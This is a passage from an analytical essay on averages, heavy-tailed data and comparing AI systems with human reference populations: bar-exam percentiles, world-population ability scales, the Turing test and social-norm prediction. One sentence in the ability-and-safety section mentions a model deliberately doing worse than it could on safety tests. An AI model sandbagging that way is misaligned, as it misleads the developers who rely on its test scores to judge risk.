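The exponent also determines the largest cases' share of the total. The top 1% begins at m × 0.01^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution, the average of all cases above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, and the overall mean is a/(a − 1) times m. The top 1%'s share of the total is 0.01 times its average, divided by the overall mean, which simplifies to 0.01^(1−1/a).

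| Tail exponent a | Share of the total held by the top 1% | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | Finite | Finite |
| 2 | 10% | Finite | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 22% | Finite | Infinite |
| 1.16 | 53% | Finite | Infinite |
| 1 or less | Not defined | Infinite | Infinite |

At a = 1.16, the top 20% hold 80% of the total, the "80/20 rule". By comparison, if the Scottish soldiers' chest measurements followed a normal curve, the largest 1% would account for about 1.1% of the total inches.

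The variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. The variance of any sample is still finite, but it tends to grow as the sample grows, because sooner or later a case turns up that is far larger than any before it. The usual margin of error depends on the variance, so it means very little here. When a is between 1 and 2, the sample mean still approaches the true mean, but slowly. With normal data, ten times the precision takes 100 times as many observations. At a = 1.5 it takes about 1,000 times as many, and at a = 1.16 about 18 million times as many.

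The sample mean is also usually too low. At a = 1.16, the largest 0.1% of cases contribute about 39% of the true mean. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and samples without them average about 61% of the true mean. The occasional sample with a gigantic case has a mean that is far too high. A researcher with one sample cannot tell from its mean whether it is too low or too high.

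When a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the sample mean tends to keep rising as data accumulate. Real quantities do have limits; a war, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. But a limit thousands of times larger than anything in the data doesn't make the sample mean any more trustworthy.

### Test scores and star performers

Data can depart from the normal curve without having a tail of this kind. In *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures* (1989), the psychologist Theodore Micceri collected 440 large sets of scores from achievement tests and psychological questionnaires. Every set failed a test of normality at the 1% level. Large samples nearly always fail such tests, as Quetelet's measurements of soldiers did, so the shapes of the distributions are more informative. Only 28% were roughly symmetrical, and some had several peaks.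 Some tails were lighter than a normal curve's, while others were as heavy as those of the double exponential distribution. In that distribution, about 1 case in 1,200 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1 in 1.7 million in a normal distribution.

Even so, the means of these scores were reliable. No one can score above 50 on a 50-question test, so no candidate can dominate the total. Micceri's results are a reason to avoid reading percentiles off a normal curve, as Galton did with mental ability, but not to distrust the average score.

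In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured performance by results such as publications, award nominations, election wins and goals. About 94% of the samples were closer to a Pareto distribution than to the normal distribution that managers often assume for employees' performance. O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that a small group of stars produces a large part of the output, and that organisations are mistaken to manage for the average worker.

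James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the choice of measures had produced much of this result. The largest study in *The Best and the Rest* counted articles in leading journals, and its sample included only researchers who had published at least one. Most of them published only one or two, so the counts cluster at the low end with a long tail of higher values, even if the quality of the researchers' work is symmetrically distributed. Elections and awards similarly record only the winners and leave out most of the range of performance. Beck and colleagues argued that measures which cover everyone in a job and combine many behaviours should have distributions closer to normal, and showed examples that did.

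This objection is good, but it does not justify using the normal curve for every purpose. A university that wants to know who will write its articles needs the distribution of articles, however lopsided. The disagreement is partly about whether "performance" means what people do or the results.

O'Boyle and Aguinis had also compared only two distributions, the normal and the Pareto, and data can fit the Pareto better than the normal without fitting either well. Harry Joo, Aguinis and Kyle Bradley compared more distributions in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), using 229 samples of individual output. A distribution whose tail eventually falls off exponentially best fit about 75% of the samples. Such a distribution still allows for star performers, but extreme ones are much rarer than under a pure Pareto distribution, so average output is easier to estimate. This substantially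 revises the claim Aguinis had made with O'Boyle.

### Incomes and wars

The evidence for heavy tails is much stronger for incomes. In *Top Incomes in the Long Run of History* (2011), Anthony Atkinson, Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez report that the share of American income going to the top 1% rose from 8.9% in 1976 to 23.5% in 2007. Pareto's rule describes only the top of the distribution, but if it described the whole, this rise would mean that the tail exponent fell from about 2.1 to about 1.5. In *Exponential and Power-Law Probability Distributions of Wealth and Income* (2001), Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko found that an exponential curve fits the great majority of American incomes, and that the Pareto tail begins somewhere in the top few per cent.

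Average income is easy to measure in a country where nearly everyone files a tax return, because no sampling is needed. A survey of a few thousand households is less reliable, because it may miss the very rich or happen to include one of them. The average is also a poor guide to how ordinary people live, since it can rise while most incomes do not change.

Wars cannot be fully counted, because the population of interest includes wars that have not happened yet. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed battle deaths in 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. For the larger wars, he estimated a tail exponent of about 0.53. An exponent that low implies an infinite mean, so in practice the average death toll of the 95 wars depends mostly on the two world wars.

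Clauset tested whether the relatively peaceful decades after 1945 showed that war had become less dangerous. He simulated many histories in which wars kept breaking out at the old rate, with sizes drawn from the old distribution. Quiet periods as long as the one after 1945 were common in these simulations. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from luck. War may still have become less dangerous, but the distribution of war sizes has such a heavy tail that a real improvement can look the same as a lucky run for a century.

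Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård disagreed in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020). They modelled the sizes of all the wars in the same collection, instead of concentrating on the largest, and looked for a date when the distribution changed. They found evidence of a change for the better, most probably in 1950. Including the smaller wars makes a change easier to detect because there are more of them. It is less clear that a change among smaller wars helps to estimate the risk of another world war, which is what most people want to know.

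In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb tried to estimate how misleading the historical average is, using estimates of deaths in large conflicts over the past two thousand years. They took the world's population as an upper limit, transformed the figures so that this limit became infinite, and fitted a Pareto-type tail using extreme value theory. They then reversed the transformation, which gave a finite mean at least three times the average of the recorded conflicts. Most of the difference comes from the fitted curve allowing for wars larger than any in the record.

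Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses, and historians may merge a century of campaigns into one conflict or split them into ten. To account for the uncertain death tolls, Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly drew figures from between the low and high estimates, and their result held up. A more serious problem is that the result depends on the shape of the curve beyond the largest war in history, where there are no data to check it. The factor of three therefore suggests that the recorded average is too low, but does not reliably measure by how much.

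### How many distributions are true power laws?

A distribution whose tail follows Pareto's rule is also called a power law. For decades researchers identified power laws by plotting the data on logarithmic scales, where a Pareto tail forms a straight line, and judging by eye whether the plot was straight enough. Many other distributions look nearly straight on such a plot, so this method was even less reliable than Galton's way of judging by eye whether data followed the normal curve.

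Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter procedure in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). They estimated the tail's starting point and exponent, then generated artificial data from the fitted power law and checked whether the real data departed from it more than the artificial data did. They also compared the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. Of 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, 17 passed the first check, which meant only that a power law was possible. Word frequency in English text was the only case in which the power law fitted very well and no alternative was a serious competitor.

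Researchers have had a similar argument about networks, where many physicists believed that the number of connections per member usually follows a power law. Anna Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks in *Scale-Free Networks Are Rare* (2019) and found the strongest kind of evidence in only 4%. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2019) that nobody should expect real networks to follow an exact power law over a long range. They required only that the distribution approximate a power law far out in its tail, and found that such networks were not rare. The two groups were largely using different definitions, and Voitalov and colleagues' is hard to refute with finite data because it concerns the far end of the tail.

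For many practical questions, it hardly matters whether the data follow a lognormal or a Pareto distribution. In a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% hold about 37% of the total, more than in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. The lognormal has a finite mean and variance, but estimates of them from a small sample will still be poor.

The choice between this lognormal and a Pareto tail matters a great deal when someone extrapolates. One can choose a Pareto tail that agrees with the lognormal on the size of a 1-in-100 case and a 1-in-10,000 case. The Pareto value is then twice as large for a 1-in-a-million case and six times as large for a 1-in-100-million case. Someone with 10,000 observations would have great difficulty telling the two apart and would need to choose between them on other grounds, such as an understanding of what produces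 the extremes.

### When the mean is enough

Counting offences treats a murder and a stolen bicycle alike, so the Philadelphia researchers also scored each offence for severity. Between the 1945 and 1958 cohorts, the number of recorded offences per 1,000 boys rose only 13%, from 1,027 to 1,160, but the share of offences with a severity score of 1,000 or more rose from under 1% to 23%. Looking only at the average number of offences would have missed most of the change.

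An average works well when each event can do only limited harm and the harms add up. Suppose a payment service makes an error in 1 out of every 1,000 transactions, and each error costs $50. The average cost is 5 cents per transaction. Over a million independent transactions, errors will cost about $50,000, with a standard deviation of about $1,600, so the company can set aside the money in advance. A test of 10,000 transactions will contain about ten errors to learn from. A steady rate of unhelpful chatbot answers is useful in the same way, provided that no single answer can do much damage.

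Another service could have a 1-in-10-billion chance per transaction of a failure that costs $500 million. The average cost is again 5 cents. But a million transactions will almost certainly cost nothing, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing at least $500 million. The test of 10,000 transactions will almost certainly find no failures and give an average cost of zero.

The mean still matters for the second service. An insurer that covers a very large number of such services, whose failures are independent, and that has enough capital to survive a few of them, should charge at least 5 cents per transaction. But the insurer cannot get that figure from the service's own record. It needs an engineer's analysis of how the failure could happen, or data from many more services. For a small company running only one of these services, even knowing the mean exactly would not help, because a single loss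 could put it out of business.

Insurers often deal with unlimited losses by writing a maximum payment into the contract. This makes their own average cost much easier to estimate, but the customer or the public still bears any harm above the limit. Engineers can sometimes do better by limiting the harm itself, for example by capping the payment the system can make without a person's approval. Where nobody can set such a limit, a long record of small losses is weak evidence about the average loss, because most of that average may come from a loss that has not occurred yet.

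## Pilots, bar exams and world-population scales: comparing an AI with the average human

The average man has the mean value of every trait at once, and such a person may not be possible. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot made this objection in 1843 using triangles. If someone measures many right-angled triangles and averages each side separately, the three averages generally don't form a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides of 5, 12 and 13 and of 15, 8 and 17 are both right-angled, but their averages are 10, 10 and 15, which form a triangle whose largest angle is about 97 degrees. The averaged longest side is always too long for a right angle unless all the triangles have the same shape.

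Something similar happens with bodies. Suppose two men have the same build, but one is 160 cm tall and the other 200 cm. For a given build, weight grows with the cube of height, so if a 180 cm man of this build weighs 80 kg, these two weigh about 56 and 110 kg. Their average height is 180 cm, but their average weight is 83 kg, so a man with both averages would have a heavier build than either of them.

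Cournot concluded that the average man was physiologically impossible, according to Sheynin's *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018). In 1888 another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, joked that after 38 years on a healthy soldier's average ration, the average man would have to die of an average disease. Cournot was right that we cannot assume the averages are compatible, but "impossible" is too strong, since plenty of men are 180 cm tall and weigh 83 kg. In 1949 Maurice Fréchet avoided that assumption by replacing the average man with a "typical" man, a real member of the population who differs as little as possible from the others.

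### The average airman

Even if an average person is possible, there may not be one in a given population. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for one in a survey of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes, and counted a man as average on a measurement if his value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most of the measurements, this range included 25% to 30% of the men. Daniels then took the measurements one at a time and discarded everyone outside the range.

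| Measurement | Men left | Men expected if the measurements were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

None of the 4,063 men was average on all ten measurements. If each range had held exactly 30% of the men and the measurements had been independent, about 6 men in a million (0.3¹⁰) would have been average on all ten, which gives an expected 0.02 men in a group of 4,063. The table gives a slightly lower figure because most of the ranges held less than 30%.

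Body measurements are correlated, which makes average men more common. Of the 143 men who remained after the sleeve measurement, 51% also had an average crotch height, compared with 27% of the whole group. Two men remained after nine measurements, about 40 times as many as would be expected if the measurements were independent. If the ten measurements were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single measurement, and 30% of the men (about 1,200) would be average on all ten. But correlation makes little difference unless it is very strong. If the measurements are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the expected number of average men is only about 0.2. With a correlation of 0.8 it is about 5.

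The result was exactly zero partly by luck, since one of the last two men could easily have passed the tenth measurement. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of these two men. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the group, so even he was outside the average range on many measurements.

Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with slightly wider ranges. None of 2,391 American and European civilians were average on all ten measurements, but three of 6,068 US military personnel were. All three were men, probably because two-thirds of the military sample were men, which pulled the means towards male proportions. Pettys-Baker and colleagues suggest that there might be 387 million average people in the world, but they seem to have treated 0.049% (three in 6,068) as 0.049.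 Using the percentage correctly gives about 3.9 million.

Daniels advised engineers to design for a range of people. About half the men would have to stoop to get through a doorway as tall as the average man, while 95% could walk upright through one 6 feet 1 inch tall. This becomes harder when several measurements matter at once. A suit that fits the middle 90% of people on each of ten independent measurements would fit only 35% of people on all ten.

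People's abilities are also only partly correlated, so perhaps hardly anyone is average at arithmetic, spelling, drawing, navigation and everything else. An AI system that matched the human average on every ability would therefore have a very unusual profile for a human. Today's systems do not have such even profiles.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

On a single exam, Cournot's problem disappears because somebody always scores in the middle. But a candidate's percentile still depends on the reference population, and a well-known claim about GPT-4 shows how much. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. It put that score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and the 213 scored by its previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th.

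Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th percentile to figures from the February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. Martínez then compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

| Reference population | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
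|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's percentile falls from the 62nd among all first-time test-takers to the 48th among those who passed, even though its answers are the same. Suppose that 27 of every 100 first-time test-takers fail. They all scored lower than GPT-4, so removing them reduces the number of people below it from 62 of 100 to 35 of 73, or about 48%.

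None of these percentiles is the "true" one. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring a comparison with first-time test-takers, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. Both choices are sensible, but comparing it with people retaking the exam is much harder to justify, because hardly anyone wants to know whether a system is better than people who have recently failed.

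A pass mark does not have this problem, because it is fixed regardless of who else sits the exam. GPT-4's score of 298 was enough to pass in every state that used the exam. Percentiles can also be misleading at the top. GPT-4 got the highest possible grade in Advanced Placement Biology, an exam for American high-school students, but OpenAI's chart shows this as only the 85th percentile because 15% of students get that grade.

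There were also doubts about the score itself. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, objects that GPT-4 had passed the exam only once and that nobody had replicated the result. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score but found problems with the grading of the essays, which made up the other half of the total. Compared with people who had passed, GPT-4 did worst on the essays, so stricter grading could have lowered its percentile further.

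Models newer than GPT-4 have made many such comparisons less informative by outscoring the experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists average about 70%, and the best models were scoring 85–88% by early 2026. Once a system beats almost everyone in the reference population, its percentile can hardly rise, however much the system improves. METR, which tests AI agents, therefore measures instead how long skilled people need for the tasks an AI can complete. In 2025 it found that this time was doubling about every seven months. The measure has no ceiling, but it still depends on which people METR times.

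### Using the whole world as the reference population

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing all these different groups with the whole world's population. It builds on ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and for several kinds of knowledge. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each a test question demands, from level 0 to level 5 or above. A question might be at level 4 for scientific knowledge and level 1 for attention.

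These ratings describe the question without counting how many people can answer it, so level 3 on one scale may be much harder for people than level 3 on another. Romero and colleagues propose to make the scales comparable with the formula

L = −log_B(p),

where L is the level, p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 10 could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100,000 could answer is at level 5. Each extra level divides the number of people who succeed by B.

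ADeLe originally assumed a base of 10 for every scale. To check this, Romero and colleagues took the questions whose highest rating was on a given scale, estimated p for each, and averaged −log₁₀(p) at each rated level. They then fitted a straight line to the averages, where a slope of m gives a base of 10^m.

| Scale | Slope | Base | People who succeed at level 1 for each one who succeeds at level 5 |
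|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (time a competent person needs) | 1.50 | 32 | About 1 million |
| Attention | 1.24 | 17 | About 87,000 |
| Metacognition | 0.83 | 6.7 | About 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 0.71 | 5.1 | About 670 |
| Comprehension | 0.20 | 1.6 | About 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.10 | 1.3 | About 2.5 |

The last column is the base multiplied by itself four times, and it shows why the uncorrected levels are so hard to compare. Reaching level 5 would be extraordinary for a person in volume but quite ordinary in spatial reasoning. The bases are rough, because each line is fitted to at most five averages. For understanding other minds, the line even slopes downwards, as if people found the more demanding questions easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few questions at the higher levels.

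### Estimating how the world would do

The formula needs p, but nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues collected results from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from 2009
- TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for children of about 9–10 and 13–14, from 2003 and 2011
- ICAR, a free reasoning test taken mostly by students and young adults, many of them American
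- a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States

They then asked language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's step length to his steps per minute, and asks how fast he walks if each step is 0.8 metres. About 19% of the students got it right. They gave a model the question, the answer, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and asked it for the chance that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would succeed in 2025, taking into account age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

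To test this method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup gives an average error of 6.8 points, so the models' adjustments helped.

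The adjustments did not help much on TIMSS, where each subgroup was a country. The models' average errors were between 12 and 16 points, compared with 13 without adjustment. The correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.53 and 0.71, compared with 0.83 without adjustment. Comparing the correlations is slightly unfair to the models, because the 0.83 is an average of separate correlations for each country, while the models' figures pool the countries. Even so, there is little sign that the adjustments improved on the raw data.

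The errors also varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the predictions were almost useless for telling which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails predictably, with errors that grow with cultural distance from the models' training data. Even if they are right, this is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the world, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

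The test was also easier than the real task, because the subgroup was always part of the group the models had to predict. Going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and nobody has the correct answers to check it against, but we can compare the models' estimates with each other, and they disagree. In 57 estimates for TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's figures for the world differed from the actual test-takers' results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' figures differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates were therefore at least 34 points from each other model's on average, so the five models' estimates cannot all be close to the truth.

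Even small errors matter at the top of the scale. With a base of 10, estimating a true success rate of 50% as 53% lowers the level by only 0.03, but estimating a true rate of 1% as 4% lowers it from 2 to 1.4. A sample of 189 people is far too small to measure a level-5 question, which one person in 100,000 could answer. Galton had the same difficulty when he estimated the number of exceptionally able people from a curve fitted mostly to the middle of the distribution.

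Romero and colleagues compare their scale to the metre, whose length was originally set by convention. They argue that once the scales are fixed, anyone can use them to compare an AI with students, doctors or another AI, and the choice of reference population matters less. This is a good defence of using the scales to compare systems, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether one person in 1,000 can do what a model did, because the answer depends directly on p.

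Using the world's population as the reference also makes "human level" easier to reach than it sounds. Romero and colleagues point out that this population includes babies and people with dementia, so a system could be above the world average and still be worse than most healthy, educated adults. For a company deciding whether to use an AI as an accountant, the ability of qualified accountants is a more relevant comparison than the world average.

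### Is the Turing test a test of being normal?

All these comparisons treat higher scores as better, but in the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine can fail by being too good. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

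In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Alexandre Kabbach argues that the Turing test assesses normal rather than exceptional intelligence. Turing reportedly told colleagues in 1943 that he only wanted a "mediocre" brain, something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Since ordinary people make mistakes, a machine must make them too if it is to pass as one. Turing suggested that it could deliberately answer arithmetic questions wrongly, pause before replying or misspell words.

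To pass as human, a chatbot would also have to make the kinds of mistakes people make. One that misspelled every third word would be as easy to spot as one that never misspelled anything. Kabbach cites a study of essays from two American admissions tests, in which only 10.7% of the essays by native English speakers had no spelling errors. He also describes a 1991 contest in which several judges took a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

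Kabbach also finds Quetelet's method in how the tests are judged. Judges differ in what they consider normal, so testers combine many verdicts and treat disagreements as error. The result depends on who the judges are, since someone from another country might find an ordinary American's small talk odd.

Kabbach concludes from this that ChatGPT and similar models are unlikely to pass consistently, because companies train them to be correct and knowledgeable. As a model improves, it may go from too bad to be normal, to good enough, to too good. He accepts that developers could train a model to make human mistakes, but thinks that finding out which mistakes are normal and rewriting the training data to include them would be a considerable scientific challenge.

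Published results support part of this argument. Kabbach cites a 2025 study by Restrepo Echavarría in which GPT-4 failed because it seemed "too smart" to be human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a larger experiment in which judges talked to a person and a model for five minutes and then chose which was human. With only basic instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen 36% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 38%. When the instructions also told the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, GPT-4.5 was chosen 73% of the time and Llama 56%. As Kabbach would expect, judges identified the models more often when they wrote in their usual manner.

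But his prediction that passing would be difficult was wrong. A written description of a character was enough, without a dataset of normal mistakes. That description was mostly about personality and style, so the experiment does not show that errors were essential. There is also little sign that better models are becoming too good to pass. With the basic instructions, GPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4o, which won only 21% of the time.

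Kabbach responds to results like these by saying that a model may pass when the conversation stays on subjects where normal and correct answers are the same, or that it may pass only temporarily, before it becomes too good. Either could be true, but together they let the theory fit almost any result. A better test would have judges ask about subjects on which people reliably make mistakes, such as mental arithmetic, to see whether models with a persona still pass.

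If the judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time, not 73% of the time. They evidently detected some difference but took it as a sign that the machine was the human. Kabbach notes that people in a Turing test try to behave as they think a normal person should, so the test may measure an ideal of normality that real people don't always meet. On that view, GPT-4.5 was closer to the judges' idea of a human than the real humans were.

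### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Tom Sühr and colleagues argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) that psychologists design and check tests of intelligence or personality for a particular human population, so a test may measure something else when given to a machine. For example, repeating a long list of digits tests a person's memory, but a computer can do it by copying the text. Sühr and colleagues want developers to design tests for AI systems and check what those tests measure before drawing conclusions about traits such as intelligence.

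Personality tests provide good evidence for this concern. They often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", and a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023), Dorner, Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed with both. A model's total score may therefore mostly reflect a tendency to agree, instead of summarising fairly consistent answers as a person's score does.

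The bar exam has a related problem. A law graduate who passes has also spent years learning to read documents, follow instructions and notice when something is missing. The exam does not need to test all of these skills, because people who can answer its questions usually have them. We cannot assume the same of a language model. *Caveat Lector* similarly says that passing the exam reveals little about how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems.

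The best reply comes from Romero and colleagues, who accept that difficulty might work very differently for people and AI systems, but cite evidence that both tend to make errors on the same questions when difficulty is measured well. Language models become less likely to succeed as addition problems get longer or anagrams get harder, and METR found that they are less likely to complete tasks that take people longer. These patterns would not exist if people and machines found completely different things difficult.

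This reply works for some uses of human tests but not others. It gives reason to expect that a model that struggles with one-hour tasks will also struggle with ten-hour tasks. But it does not show that a model with a high exam score has a lawyer's other skills, or that a model's answers to a personality test mean what a person's would. Those claims need separate evidence, such as comparing models' exam scores with the quality of their work for actual clients.

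A correlation can also have exceptions. Romero and colleagues take some of their evidence from a 2024 study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. It found that the models made more errors on harder questions but were not completely reliable even on the easiest ones. A person who can solve hard equations rarely gets a simple sum wrong, so people may not think to check a model's answers to easy questions.

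### Ability and safety

A percentile of ability can be useful to people working on safety. If a model does better than most specialists on questions about dangerous viruses, its developer has a reason to worry about what a malicious user could do with its help. A low score offers limited reassurance, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have done worse than it could. The relevant comparison is with people who could cause the harm, and the developer would learn very little from a score above the world average.

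A percentile gives much less information about how a system fails. Suppose two legal assistants each answer 900 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, which puts them at the same percentile. The first assistant's 100 wrong answers are all vague, and any lawyer would notice and correct them. The second gives 99 answers of that kind and confidently invents one court deadline, and a client who relied on that deadline could lose a case.

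A percentile also doesn't measure how many people a mistake affects. Even a model at the 99th percentile could give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about a law it has misunderstood. Comparing outcomes, such as crashes per mile for human drivers and driverless cars, measures safety more directly, although the result also depends on which drivers and roads are chosen.

An exam also measures what candidates can do when they are trying to answer correctly, not what they will do when they have other aims or more freedom. US states investigate bar applicants' character rather than relying on the exam to judge their honesty, and a lawyer who steals from clients can lose their licence whatever their exam score.

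## Everyday social norms: models that predict the average judgement

Whether it is rude to read a newspaper at a party depends much more on people's opinions than the correct answer to a bar exam question does. Researchers have therefore started scoring models on social norms by how closely they match a population's average opinion, which means the average man's opinion is treated as the correct answer.

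### Beating 555 Americans

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting, belching and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church, to make 555 scenarios. In a January 2023 survey, 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) had rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

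The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times per scenario to estimate the average rating to two decimal places, then averaged its answers. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the real averages and were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 people. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates. GPT-4.5 was still closer to the real averages than 553 people (99.6%). With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7% of people, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

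### Why the average is easy to beat people with

Part of this result comes from the method, which compares an estimate of the average with individual opinions that scatter around that average. Suppose five people rate three activities, and a model's estimate of the average rating is off by a full point for each activity.

| | Singing on a bus | Eating in class | Reading in a bar | Mean distance from the average |
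|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Cal | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Dee | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1.67 |
| Eve | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Average of the five | 3 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |

Ana, Ben and Cal each match the average exactly on one question, but the model never does. The model still does better than all five people because none of them is close to the average on every question, just as none of Daniels's airmen was average on all ten measurements.

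The real survey allows a rough estimate of this advantage. The average of 40 ratings for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 points, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings were normally distributed, one person's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average, and the mean of six or seven people's ratings would be about 0.68 points from it, so GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as a group of six or seven ordinary people. That is still a good result, since a model that gave every scenario the same rating would have explained none of the variance, but it sounds less remarkable than beating everyone in the survey.

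The tasks also differed, since the model estimated what others would say while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared norm, not a personal preference. This is plausible for fighting in church. But some people think swearing in a bar is fine even though they know others dislike it, and the test counts their dissent as error. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest.

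A mismatched comparison can even reverse a result. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade text. The average of five models' scores seemed closer to human opinion than one person's scores did, but the comparison used the mean of three human raters for the models and only one other rater for the person. When the researchers compared both with the same two-rater mean, the person did better on the subjective criteria.

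### Common sense as agreement with other people

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) put the same questions to people and models. The researchers collected 4,407 statements, ranging from plain facts to aphorisms, and asked each of 2,046 people whether they agreed with a random 50 of them and whether most others would. Respondents are scored against the majority's answers rather than an expert's judgement of which statements are true. The score is √(c × a), where c is how often a respondent agrees with the majority and a is how often they correctly predict the majority's answer.

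Models did much worse on this test. Of 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people. The yes-or-no format may explain some of the difference from the norms study, because a model cannot reduce its error by giving an answer in between. Many of the models were also old by the time the study appeared in February 2026.

Nguyen and colleagues then used each model to simulate a population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted this as 90% of the simulated population saying yes. They scored each statement by how widely people agreed on it and how well people predicted that agreement. The simulated scores had a correlation of at most 0.43 with the real ones, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because each half has only half the raters, which makes its scores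 noisier. By the standard formula for split samples, a perfect simulation would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the full sample.

### Ninety societies

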